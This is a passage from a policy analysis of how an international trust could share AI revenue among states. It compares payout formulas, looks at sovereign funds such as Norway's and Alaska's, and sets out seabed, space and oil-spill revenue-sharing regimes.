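The simplest formula gives every state the same amount per person. Another divides each state's population by its income per head and shares the money in proportion to the result. State A's score is 300 million divided by $60,000, or 5,000. B scores 2,500, C 20,000 and D 80,000, for a total of 107,500, so D gets 74.4% of the money. The table also includes two other formulas: an equal sum for each state, and a share in proportion to what each has paid.

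| State | By population | By population divided by income | Equal per state | By payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.70bn | $0.57bn | $3.08bn | $5.28bn |
| B | $1.23bn | $0.29bn | $3.08bn | $5.28bn |
| C | $2.46bn | $2.29bn | $3.08bn | $1.76bn |
| D | $4.93bn | $9.17bn | $3.08bn | $0 |

Dividing by population gives each person $12.32. This is easy to explain and suits the argument that people own the world's resources in common. But it sends as much to A and B together as to D. B would still object, because it pays $6bn and gets back $1.23bn.

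The income formula heavily favours poor countries. It pays $22.92 per person in D, $11.46 in C, $2.87 in B and $1.91 in A. A, B and C would resist it because each would get less than under the population formula, which pays the same amount per person everywhere. C would get about $0.17bn less. D would have to offer them something to get the formula it prefers.

The income formula imposes only a tiny penalty on growth. If D's income per head rose by 10%, its people would earn another $200bn a year and its allocation would fall by about $0.23bn.

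False statistics are a bigger problem. If D overstated its population by 10%, it would gain $0.28bn under the population formula. Under the income formula it would gain $0.43bn, because the invented people would also lower its reported income per person. The trust should therefore use outside estimates, such as the United Nations' population figures. Members of the International Seabed Authority, which has considered formulas of this kind, would have the same incentive to misreport.

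An equal sum per state favours small countries, so small island states would have good reason to support it. It would give $30.80 to each person in B and $7.70 to each person in D. Sharing by payment would return to each state what it paid in, minus costs. That would satisfy A and B, but D would get nothing and the trust would have no purpose.

### Holding back money from a member in arrears

A has paid half of what it owes, so the trust could pay it half of its allocation. Under the population formula, A would receive $1.85bn and the other $1.85bn would go into escrow until A paid its debt.

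This makes it cheaper for A to pay. If A sent the missing $6bn, it would get $1.58bn of that back through the payout, so clearing the debt would cost it $4.42bn overall without the escrow. With the escrow, it would still cost A $2.57bn, because the trust would also release the $1.85bn.

Under the income formula, the escrow would hold only $0.29bn, because most of the money would go to poor countries and the trust would have little to withhold from rich ones.

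The treaty also has to settle what happens if A never pays. If the trust eventually divided the $1.85bn among the others, D would collect more than $1bn of it and would have a reason to hope A stayed in default. Applying the money to A's debt would be simpler, and would reduce that debt to $4.15bn.

### Paying out at once or building a fund

In 2023, Lea County in New Mexico received $180 million in oil and gas taxes, according to the Center for American Progress' *Investing in the Nation's Future*. That was an 800 percent increase on the year before and nearly double the county's annual budget. A government that spends such a windfall as it arrives, or cuts other taxes because of it, comes to depend on the next boom. New Mexico puts some of its state oil revenue into a fund that pays out 4 percent of its five-year average balance.

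The trust could do something similar. Suppose it saved the whole $12.32bn each year, earned 3% above inflation and paid out only those earnings. The first year's payout would be $0.37bn, or 37 cents a person. The annual payout would take about 33 years to reach $12.32bn, and by then D would have received about half as much in total as if the trust had paid out each year's revenue immediately. After that, the payments could continue forever, even if the levy ended.

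Saving the money is usually a bad choice for a poor country. D's people are probably poorer now than their grandchildren will be, and a clinic built this year starts saving lives this year. Saving makes more sense for oil revenue, which will run out, than for AI revenue, which may keep growing. A large fund would also tempt its members to raid it. But the trust may still need to save enough to smooth its payments, and two existing funds have long used spending rules.

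#### Norway

Norway puts all of the government's net cash flow from petroleum into its fund, and only parliament can decide to take money out. Since 2001 a guideline has limited withdrawals. As the Norwegian Ministry of Finance explains in *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*, they should follow the fund's expected real return (its return after inflation) over time. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. It may spend more in a recession, and it spreads the effect of large changes in the fund's value over several years.

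Norwegian governments have used that flexibility and then mostly returned to the rule. The pensions magazine IPE reported that the government used 3.6% of the fund in 2021, during the pandemic, and planned to use 2.6% in 2022. The 2027 budget proposes spending NOK 608.4 billion, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

These percentages are small, but the fund is so large that its money was to cover 26.8 percent of budget spending under the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. IPE reported that the fund's managers have warned that governments could run it down if they spent more in each weak year. The managers proposed a rule that would let spending rise in a slump but aim for smaller deficits over time.

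#### Alaska

Alaska's constitution requires at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and similar income to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can't spend the principal without amending the constitution, but it can spend the earnings. The Alaska Supreme Court, in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, set out the formula for the annual dividend:

1. Add up the fund's net income for the last five financial years and take 21% of the total.
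2. Move half of that into a dividend account.
3. Divide the money in the account by the number of eligible residents.

If the fund had earned $20bn over five years, the first step would give $4.2bn and the second $2.1bn. Dividing the $2.1bn among 600,000 people would give each person $3,500.

Alaska followed its dividend formula from 1983 to 2015, according to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026). In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, which reduced the payment to $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued. The court ruled that the constitution protects deposits into the fund but not dividends, so the legislature must approve dividends every year and the governor can veto them.

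In 2018 the state began making an annual transfer from the fund to pay for both dividends and public services. *Alaska Statutes Title 37. Public Finance § 37.13.140. Income*, reproduced by FindLaw, sets the amount available at 5 percent of the fund's average market value in the first five of the last six financial years. The legislature chooses how much of the transfer goes to dividends. The old dividend formula is still in law, but legislators no longer follow it.

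| Year | Dividend | State election year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Yes |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend*. The 2024 payment included $298.17 of energy relief (Juneau Empire, *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*), and the 2026 payment included $200 (Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years (Juneau Empire, *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 payment was the smallest ever (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025).

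Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that the old formula would have paid about $3,650 in 2026, at a cost of $2.4 billion. Budget slides from the Alaska Legislature show that paying it would have turned a projected $150 million surplus into a $1.53 billion deficit. Legislators had to choose between dividends and services, and mostly prioritized services.

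To sustain a 5% annual draw, the Alaska Permanent Fund has to earn an average of 5% plus inflation. It fell short in the year to June 2023, when it earned 5.18%, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings* (2023). In the year to June 2026 it earned 12.42% and ended at $91.9 billion, but the legislature didn't approve the usual transfer to protect the principal from inflation, an estimated $1.5 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). The draw can come only from a separate earnings account, which could run out even while the principal is worth tens of billions. The fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment to merge that account with the principal, according to the Corporation.

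Alaska's experience suggests that a payout formula in an ordinary law is safe only until legislators need the money. A treaty would protect the formula better, but once D's allocation reached its treasury, its legislature could still spend some of the money on things other than payouts, as Alaska's has done.

### A boom and a slump

Receipts can change quickly. Sabbatini reported that Alaska's legislators began 2026 with an oil price forecast of about $62 a barrel. By mid-May, after war broke out with Iran, the price was about $116.

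Suppose the trust's net proceeds have been $12.32bn a year for five years. An AI boom doubles them for one year, a slump then cuts them to half their usual level, and after that they return to normal. The table shows D's allocation under the population formula, first if the trust pays out each year's proceeds and then if it pays out the average of the latest five years.

| Year | Net proceeds | D's allocation, no averaging | D's allocation, five-year average |
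|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | $12.32bn | $4.93bn | $4.93bn |
| Boom | $24.64bn | $9.86bn | $5.91bn |
| Slump | $6.16bn | $2.46bn | $5.42bn |
| Each of the next three years | $12.32bn | $4.93bn | $5.42bn |
| The year after that | $12.32bn | $4.93bn | $4.44bn |

Without averaging, D's allocation falls by 75% in a single year, and a government that had hired nurses during the boom would have to dismiss them. With averaging, the largest fall is 18%, and D's finance ministry can foresee it years ahead.

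Averaging works only if the trust has money in hand. In this case the boom comes first, so the trust can save $9.86bn and spend it later, though by the last of the three normal years it would still be $1.23bn short. If the slump came first, the trust would receive $6.16bn and owe its members $11.09bn. It would immediately need $4.93bn, equal to about three and a half years of deposits into the reserve. The founders should build the reserve before they promise a five-year average, or start by averaging over fewer years.

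### Treasuries

Paying a national treasury is cheap and quick, and it lets an elected government decide whether its people most need clinics, roads or cash. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that Norway's fund pays for public services, while Alaska's pays dividends.

The main objection is that windfalls may make governments worse. A government funded by oil doesn't need its citizens' taxes, so it may have less reason to listen to them. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But other differences between the countries could explain this pattern. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency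 for them to become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources.

Studies within one country avoid some of this difficulty. In Brazil, local governments near offshore oil fields receive royalties because of geology rather than their own actions. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) found in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* that these governments reported spending much more on public services. Household surveys and official records showed far less improvement than the spending should have bought, and in some areas perhaps none.

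Another Brazilian study is closer to the trust's situation because it looks at transfers that depend on population. Federal payments to towns jump when a town's population passes certain thresholds. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) compared towns just above and just below those thresholds. The larger payments led to more corruption and to less educated candidates for mayor.

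Some of the money also leaves the country. *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2017) compared petroleum income with offshore bank deposits. It estimated that about 15% of a petroleum windfall in autocracies ends up in secret accounts, and found no such effect where governments face strong checks. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) estimated that about 7.5% of aid leaked in 22 countries that depended heavily on it. At that rate, D would lose $0.37bn of its $4.93bn each year, which would be serious, though most of the money would still arrive.

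These studies are good reasons to audit D's government, but they are weaker evidence that the trust would damage D's politics. The $4.93bn is only about 0.25% of D's national income, so the government would still depend on its taxpayers.

### Earmarked programmes

The trust could require governments to spend the money on health or schools. This would reassure voters in A, but a government can shift its own money to other uses. If D already spends $5bn on clinics, it can put the trust's $4.93bn into clinics and spend the money this frees on fighter jets.

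A government can also abandon the conditions. When the World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline from Chad to the coast of Cameroon, Chad passed a law in 1999 reserving most of its direct oil revenue for priorities such as health and education, and 10% for future generations. The money passed through an account in London. Once the oil was flowing, Chad abolished the fund for future generations and added security to the list of priorities. The Bank suspended its loans in January 2006, but by then it had little leverage. Chad repaid the Bank in 2008 and the arrangement ended.

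The trust would have more leverage than the World Bank had, because it would make a new payment every year. It could check whether D's total spending on clinics had risen, instead of tracing its own dollars. But D's government could fairly ask why A, which also receives an allocation, may spend its share as it likes.

### Individuals

Giving money directly to people bypasses their government's budget. A common fear is that recipients will stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested this with Alaska's dividend. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began in 1982. Overall employment in Alaska didn't fall relative to this mix, but the share of people in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They argue that some people worked less, but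 that the dividend also increased spending in local shops and restaurants, which created jobs.

This is good evidence about a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year in a rich state, but it doesn't show what people would do with a payment large enough to live on.

Evidence from poor countries is also encouraging. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-off transfers of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. They randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money. Recipients consumed more, and so did neighbours who had received nothing. Prices barely rose, and each dollar transferred added about $2.50 to the local economy.

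*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports another Kenyan experiment, which compared monthly payments for 12 years, monthly payments for two years and a single lump sum. After two years, none of them had made people work less overall. Lump sums and the promise of 12 years of payments helped people start businesses more than two years of payments did. A dividend that people can count on may therefore do more good than one that a legislature resets every year.

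The trust's payments would be much smaller than these. Even under the income formula, a family of five in D would get about $115 a year and take almost nine years to collect $1,000. If each transfer cost $1 to send, fees would take 8% of a $12.32 payment. D could instead use its $4.93bn to give $1,000 each to nearly five million of its poorest households, and choose different households the following year. That would probably do more good than giving everyone $12, but D would have to decide who was poorest and disappoint everyone else.

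Trammell and Ho describe another option, which is to give people shares instead of cash. Some advocates worry that governments will stop paying people whose work they no longer need, and shares would be harder to take away. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly.

One weakness of shares is that poor people may sell them too soon. Yelizarova recalls that when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union, many sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few people became extremely rich. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians avoids part of this problem by holding children's money in trust until they are adults. A windfall trust could make each person's claim impossible to sell.

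For a trust the size of the four-state trust, paying the treasury is probably the best default, with an audit of total spending. The case for paying individuals would be much stronger if payments rose to hundreds of dollars a person, because governments would then have far more to steal and fees would take only a small share of each payment.

### Governments that steal the money or lack recognition

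If soldiers overthrow D's government, or auditors find that its ministers have taken a third of last year's allocation, the trust could hold D's money in escrow, pay it directly to D's people, or give it to aid agencies.

Money in escrow is safe, but it helps nobody until it is released. After the Taliban took Afghanistan in 2021, the United States froze the Afghan central bank's reserves, and in 2022 it moved $3.5 billion of them to a new foundation in Switzerland. By 2025 the foundation had earned several hundred million dollars on the reserves but had spent nothing on helping Afghans. A time limit would prevent this. For instance, if D's dispute lasted more than a year, the trust could start paying through another channel.

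D's rulers would say that the trust was interfering in their country's affairs, and they might be right if A and B had made the decision. A could placate its own voters by accusing D of corruption whenever they complained. One way to limit this is to pay whichever government the UN General Assembly has seated. But after the Taliban's victory and the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the Assembly left the previous governments' envoys in place. In such cases, the trust would owe money to a government that had an ambassador but no treasury. To decide whether a government was stealing the money, an independent panel could apply a published test, such as whether it had failed two audits in a row.

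Direct payment would bypass D's ministers, but it requires a list of people and a way to reach them. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. The rulers can also ban the payments, or tax them through the exchange rate. In *How the Assad Regime Systematically Diverts Tens of Millions in Aid*, Natasha Hall, Karam Shaar and Munqeth Othman Agha (2021) describe how Syria's central bank made UN agencies change dollars at an official rate far below the market rate, and calculate that the government captured 51 cents of every aid dollar exchanged this way in 2020. The objection to direct payment is also stronger than the objection to escrow, because a foreign body would be running a welfare programme in a country whose government had forbidden it.

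Agencies already have staff and clinics in many such places. In 2007 the United States, Switzerland and Kazakhstan agreed to set up an independent foundation, BOTA, with $84 million that Swiss authorities had frozen in a bribery case involving Kazakh officials. BOTA spent the money on poor families in Kazakhstan and helped more than 200,000 children and young people before it closed in 2014. It worked partly because Kazakhstan's government had agreed to it. Without such an agreement, agencies depend on the rulers for visas and permits. Their own costs also come out of the allocation, and they answer mainly to donors, so D's people would have little control over what they did.

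The founders could answer part of the sovereignty objection in advance by naming D's people as the beneficiaries and its government as their usual agent. By joining on those terms, a government would agree that the trust could replace it as agent. Some governments would refuse to sign for that reason, and those most likely to steal the money would have the strongest reason to.

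## Seabed and space: treaty rules for sharing extraction revenue

In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments agreed to share some of the revenue from the ocean floor. The convention sets a charge on oil and minerals from the outer part of each country's continental shelf, and makes the minerals of the deep seabed the property of mankind as a whole. It is the closest legal precedent for a windfall revenue trust, with more than 170 parties and a permanent institution, the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica, to share out the money, though there seems to have been none to share so far.

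### Oil from the outer shelf

A coastal state has exclusive rights to the minerals within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) of its coast. Where its continental shelf extends further, it has rights to the minerals there too. Many governments originally wanted this outer shelf to belong to everyone, but coastal states got it and promised to share part of the revenue. *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a report by Bombaka and Tippet for Greenpeace, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, describes this as a political compromise.

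Under Article 82, according to the text in Sodir's *United Nations convention on the law of the sea*, a coastal state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it pays 1% of the value or volume produced. The rate then rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, and stays there.

A field producing $1bn of oil a year would therefore cost its government $10m in the sixth year, $20m in the seventh and $70m a year from the twelfth. Over 20 years the payments would total $840m, or 4.2% of the value produced. But an oil field usually produces most in its early years, when the rate is zero or low. If output started at $1bn and fell by 10% a year, the payments would total about $223m over 20 years, or 2.5% of the value produced.

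A developing country is exempt from payments on a mineral it produces if it is a net importer of that mineral. A poor country that imports most of its oil would owe nothing on oil from its outer shelf, but an equally poor oil exporter would pay the full rate.

No country appears to have made a payment under Article 82 yet. *Bay Du Nord Offshore Oil Production Project Clears Threshold Regulatory Hurdle* describes a planned Canadian oil field as a step closer to being the first in the world to trigger the article. The Norwegian company Equinor would build it about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland, according to The Canadian Press (2026). Article 82 requires no payment for the first five years of production, so the first payment is unlikely before the mid-2030s.

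Canada ratified the convention in 2003 without deciding who would pay. *Offshore oil development in uncharted legal waters* identified whether government or industry should pay as one of the main questions Canada would have to answer. CP24's *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project's UN fees* (2026) reported that the federal government agreed in March 2026 to cover the bill, which provincial officials said could reach $1bn. Other countries would get the same money either way, but Canadian taxpayers would pay it instead of the company earning the oil profits. Under a windfall trust, State A could also pay on behalf of its AI companies, unless the treaty required it to charge them.

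The convention is also vague about what happens to the money next. States must pay "through the Authority", which must distribute the payments to member states on the basis of "equitable sharing criteria". A 2009 study for the Authority concluded that the Authority didn't have to distribute the benefits directly, while a 2021 report by its finance committee called it a conduit. In *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report for the Authority, Cooper thinks the Authority could put the money into a fund. That reading is possible, but the treaty's wording more plainly supports a government that expects cash.

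### Minerals that belong to everyone

The convention calls the seabed beyond the continental shelves the Area, and no state or company may claim it or its minerals. Article 137 vests all rights to these minerals in mankind as a whole, "on whose behalf the Authority shall act". Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, had called for such an arrangement in 1967. A company can own and sell the minerals once it has recovered them under the Authority's rules.

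Companies are mainly interested in polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to Bombaka and Tippet, but nobody has begun commercial mining in the Area.

The Authority can charge for the minerals much as a landowner would, because it acts for their owner. A windfall trust would have no such right over AI revenue.

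### What a mining company would pay

Governments are still negotiating the charges for seabed mining. IGF's *System Of Payment For The Exploitation Of Mineral Resources In The Area* (2026), a presentation by an intergovernmental forum on mining, covers a basic royalty, a second royalty for environmental costs and a share of the profit when a company transfers its mining rights. Cooper expects a basic royalty of 2.5% of the metal's value for five years and 7.5% after that, plus $1.5m a year in fixed fees. A mine selling $2bn of metal a year would owe annual royalties of $50m at first and $150m later.

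The negotiators have also designed an "equalisation measure". Each mining company needs a member state to sponsor it, and some sponsors would tax its profits much less than others. The measure is meant to make companies pay similar total amounts whichever state sponsors them. Most delegates at the March 2026 talks supported it as a way to stop companies from choosing sponsors for their low taxes (Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026)). A windfall trust could copy the idea by charging a higher levy on companies that pay little tax at home.

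Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2023 that a typical mine would pay the Authority $90m to $105m a year on average. The Authority would first deduct its running costs, currently about $13.5m a year. It must also compensate developing countries that mine the same metals on land and lose income because of seabed mining. If one mine paid $100m and a quarter of that went on compensation, $61.5m would remain. An equal split among 170 countries would give each about $360,000.

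### Three votes can block a decision

The Authority's council has 36 members, which the full assembly elects from five groups. A 1994 agreement, which changed parts of the convention to meet objections from rich countries, sets their sizes:

- Group A: four major consumers or importers of the metals.
- Group B: four of the largest investors in seabed mining.
- Group C: four major exporters of the same metals.
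- Group D: six developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked and island states.
- Group E: 18 countries chosen for geographical balance.

Groups A, B and C each form a voting chamber, and the developing countries in D and E form a fourth. If the council can't reach consensus, most decisions on important matters need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any chamber can block them. Three countries in a chamber of four can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 support.

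The rules for mining and for sharing the revenue are even harder to pass because the council must adopt them by consensus, so a single member can hold them up with a formal objection. Consensus protects every interest on the council, but it is a poor way to choose a payout formula, since any formula gives some members less than they would get under another.

The 1994 agreement also promised the United States a seat in Group A if it joined the convention, but the United States has never joined. The founders of a windfall trust could likewise offer a country a guaranteed seat and a share in a veto and still fail to persuade it to join.

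In July 2026, 49 members of the International Seabed Authority were at least two years behind on their dues, and six had never paid anything, according to the Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026). The convention has a rule like the UN's for suspending the votes of members two years behind, but the committee was only then recommending a procedure for applying it.

### Dividing the royalties

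In 2022 the Authority's secretariat published a study of three possible formulas for dividing the royalties. Each starts with a country's share of world population and adjusts it in favour of poorer countries. The study's preferred option was the geometric mean formula, and the finance committee agreed in 2023 that this was a useful starting point.

The payouts in Cooper's report are almost exactly proportional to population divided by income per head, the formula that would give D 74.4% of the four-state trust's money. The Authority's version adds a minimum share of about 0.01% and a maximum of 16.31%. Only India reaches the maximum, without which it would get more than a quarter of the money.

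If the International Seabed Authority had $250m a year to share, India would receive $40.8m, or about three cents a person. Nepal, which is poorer, would receive $3.4m, or about 12 cents a person. Singapore and Fiji would both receive the minimum of $28,788, although Singapore's income per head is ten times Fiji's.

Bombaka and Tippet use a newer formula, prepared by the economist Dale Squires for the finance committee in 2025, that also accounts for countries' vulnerability. They assume that three mines open in 2028 and three more in 2031. After costs and compensation, the Authority would have about $70m a year to share at first and $709m a year once all six mines were at full production and paying the higher royalty. These amounts, and the last two columns of the table, are in 2018 dollars.

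| Country | Cooper: $250m to share | Bombaka and Tippet: 2028–2030 | Bombaka and Tippet: 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $2.5m | $2.3m | $23.6m |
| Egypt | $3.4m | $1.4m | $13.7m |
| Nigeria | $9.1m | $1.9m | $19.2m |
| Fiji | $0.03m | $0.07m | $0.69m |

Some countries' shares depend heavily on which formula is used. The newer one raises Brazil's share from 1% to 3.3% and cuts Nigeria's from 3.7% to 2.7%, so Brazil would have good reason to favor it and Nigeria to defend the older one.

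Neither formula would make much difference to national budgets. On Bombaka and Tippet's figures, the average African country would receive $344,000 a year at first and about $3.4m a year from 2036. The Marshall Islands would initially get $11,000 a year, compared with the $31m or so a year it has earned by selling access to its tuna.

Greenpeace has an obvious interest in showing that mining would bring countries little money, but its assumption of six mines is fairly generous when none exists and opening three of them in 2028 now looks very unlikely. Cooper, writing for the Authority itself, also concludes that the payments would be too small to have a meaningful effect in most countries. Greenpeace's claim that mining companies would receive 98% of the early revenue is less persuasive, because that is their income before costs and doesn't show their profit.

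The payouts are small mostly because the levy base is small. Even at full production, all six mines together would leave less to share than the $800m a year that a 2% levy would raise from OpenAI alone.

### The Common Heritage Fund

Because the cash payments would be so small, the Authority is considering a Common Heritage Fund that would pay for ocean research and training instead. The idea grew out of the 2022 study. In 2023 the finance committee discussed draft objectives under which the fund would spend its money on worthwhile projects rather than accumulate it.

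Cooper proposes a two-part trust account inside the Authority. The first part would use the sharing formula to set the maximum each country could receive, and a country would get money only if it submitted an acceptable project. One-fifth of this part would go to exceptionally promising projects. The second part would fund national and regional research centres. The Authority has two so far, in China and Egypt.

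Pooling the money has advantages. A research centre that serves a whole region could be worth more to Fiji than $28,788 in its treasury. As Cooper recommends, the fund could also refuse to pay for work that mining companies are already obliged to do, so that it wouldn't subsidise the industry.

But a small country might struggle to use the first part. Cooper would offer countries grants of up to $15,000 to help prepare their applications, and $15,000 is more than half of Fiji's share of the $250m. A simple cash transfer would cost much less to administer. Countries would also have to apply to the fund for money that is supposed to be theirs already, and the permitted uses might not include what they need most. State D, for example, couldn't spend the money on clinics.

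The fund is still a concept. In July 2026 the finance committee was discussing whether to distribute money directly or through projects, and what conditions to attach. Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina were among the countries that insisted that other ways of sharing the money remain open (Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026)).

### Mining under American law

A company may soon try to mine the Area without the Authority's permission. In March 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced it would apply for a licence under United States law. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

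The application relies on a 1980 US law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, sped up its procedure, and the company filed a combined application (Ocean Mining Intel). The combined application covers many of the areas that the company's other subsidiaries are exploring under contracts with the Authority. NOAA had not yet decided on it in July, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

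The 1980 law originally taxed seabed metals at 0.75% of their value and set up a trust fund to hold the money for sharing under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined anything. A company mining under an American licence would now owe nothing to that fund, and the Authority could not collect a royalty because it would have no contract with the company.

Members of the convention could respond by refusing to let their companies buy the metal. Article 137 bars anyone from acquiring minerals from the Area except under the convention's rules, and bars members from recognising any other claim to them. The threat of a boycott could be serious, because banks and customers want to know that a seller owns what it is selling. But a boycott would work only if the main buyers took part, and the United States could buy the metal itself. If the first mine succeeded under an American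 licence, other companies would have less reason to pay the Authority up to 7.5%.

In July 2025 the International Seabed Authority began an inquiry into whether The Metals Company was complying with its contracts. Two of the company's subsidiaries, which explore under the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga, sued the Authority in June 2026, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. These are the first contentious cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The chamber has so far issued only provisional orders. A windfall trust would need a similar court, since its members and their companies would inevitably dispute what they owed.

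The Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining. It published a consolidated draft on 23 December 2025 (International Seabed Authority, 2026), and delegates worked on a revised version in July 2026 without completing it. Mongabay reported that talks would resume in March 2027. By the end of the July session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause. In November, governments were pressing for a ban before the COP31 climate summit (MiningMX, *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31*, 2026).

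The legal scholars Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn argue that the Authority can't lawfully approve mining until it has adopted rules for sharing the benefits as well as the mining rules, according to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. Murray (2026) notes in *Deep sea mining in 2026* that the council's March 2026 session left benefit sharing unresolved. If the two scholars are right, poor countries have a strong bargaining position, because nobody can mine under the convention until members agree how to share the money. But an American licence becomes more attractive the longer that agreement takes.

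Negotiators of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea agreed to share revenue from mining the international seabed but left the formula for later. That probably made the convention easier to sign, and the delay caused no problems for decades because nobody was ready to mine. The founders of a windfall trust would have less time to agree on a formula, since AI companies already have large revenues.

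### Space

The law on space resources is much less detailed. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, countries should explore and use space for the benefit of all, and they may not claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory. The treaty doesn't require anyone to share mining revenue, and it doesn't specify whether a company may own what it extracts. A 2015 American law allows American companies to own the resources they extract.

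The Moon Agreement of 1979 is closer to the seabed rules. It declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its members to create a system for sharing the benefits when mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

Morgan Saletta and Kevin Orrman-Rossiter suggested in 2018 that space mining companies should pay into an international fund modelled on Alaska's, which would pay a dividend to everyone on Earth. Paying people directly is appealing, but the sums may be very small.

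*The final investment frontier*, published by UNSW BusinessThink, summarises work by Ben McKeown and colleagues at the University of New South Wales, who tested a royalty on a hypothetical mine extracting ice from the Moon, mainly to make rocket fuel. With corporate tax at 15%, the mine would stop being worth the investment if the royalty exceeded about 2% of revenue. Where the ice was unevenly spread, a 2% royalty would reduce the amount worth extracting by 25% and the project's value by 30%. Even if the industry grew by 6% a year, people in low-income countries would receive less than $7 each in total over 50 years.

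McKeown and colleagues prefer a fund that invests in space mining and shares its returns with the world. The industry would gain capital instead of losing revenue to a royalty. This makes sense for an industry that doesn't exist yet, because a royalty would raise no money until the industry has revenue.

A fund that began with $2bn and earned 10% a year would have about $235bn after 50 years, or $187bn if costs reduced the return to 9.5%. With 2% annual inflation, $235bn would buy what $87bn buys today, which is about $9 each for 10 billion people.

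Most of that growth would come from leaving the money invested for half a century, which a fund could also do with ordinary company shares at much lower risk. McKeown and colleagues suggest that investors might reasonably demand a return of about 25% a year before backing a space mining project. Somebody would also have to provide the first $2bn. If governments such as D's contributed and the mines failed, they would lose money they could have spent at home, whereas a royalty would cost them nothing.

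## What existing commodity and climate funds have achieved

The seabed and space rules have produced little or no money to share, but other international funds have collected and spent money for years. Anyone deciding whether to join a windfall trust could ask who pays into each fund, whether they have to, how much it has collected, who decides how to spend the money, and who receives it.

### Companies that pay for oil spills

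The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay for damage from tanker spills. Governments created them by treaty, and oil companies finance them. The main one, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states, 34 of which also belong to a Supplementary Fund for very large spills.

A company has to contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one calendar year. IOPC Funds (2025) describes how the 1992 Fund collects the money:

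1. Each member state reports the name and address of every company above the threshold, and how much oil it received.
2. The member states decide how much money the fund needs.
3. The fund divides that sum by the total tonnage to get a rate per tonne.
4. It invoices each company, which pays the fund directly. The state is liable only if it has volunteered to be.

Members set a levy of £8m for general costs, due in March 2026. Companies had received about 1.445 billion tonnes of oil in 2024, so the rate was just over half a penny a tonne. Separate levies for three past spills brought the total to £34.5m, or about 2.4p a tonne. A refinery that received ten million tonnes every year would owe roughly £236,000. A company just over the threshold would owe about £3,500, so it would have little reason to keep its receipts below the threshold.

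By November 2025 the 1992 Fund had received 99.58% of all the contributions it had ever levied on companies, according to the International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In 2025 the Fund invoiced 261 contributors for a total of more than £62m. The IOPC Funds have paid £823m in compensation since 1978.

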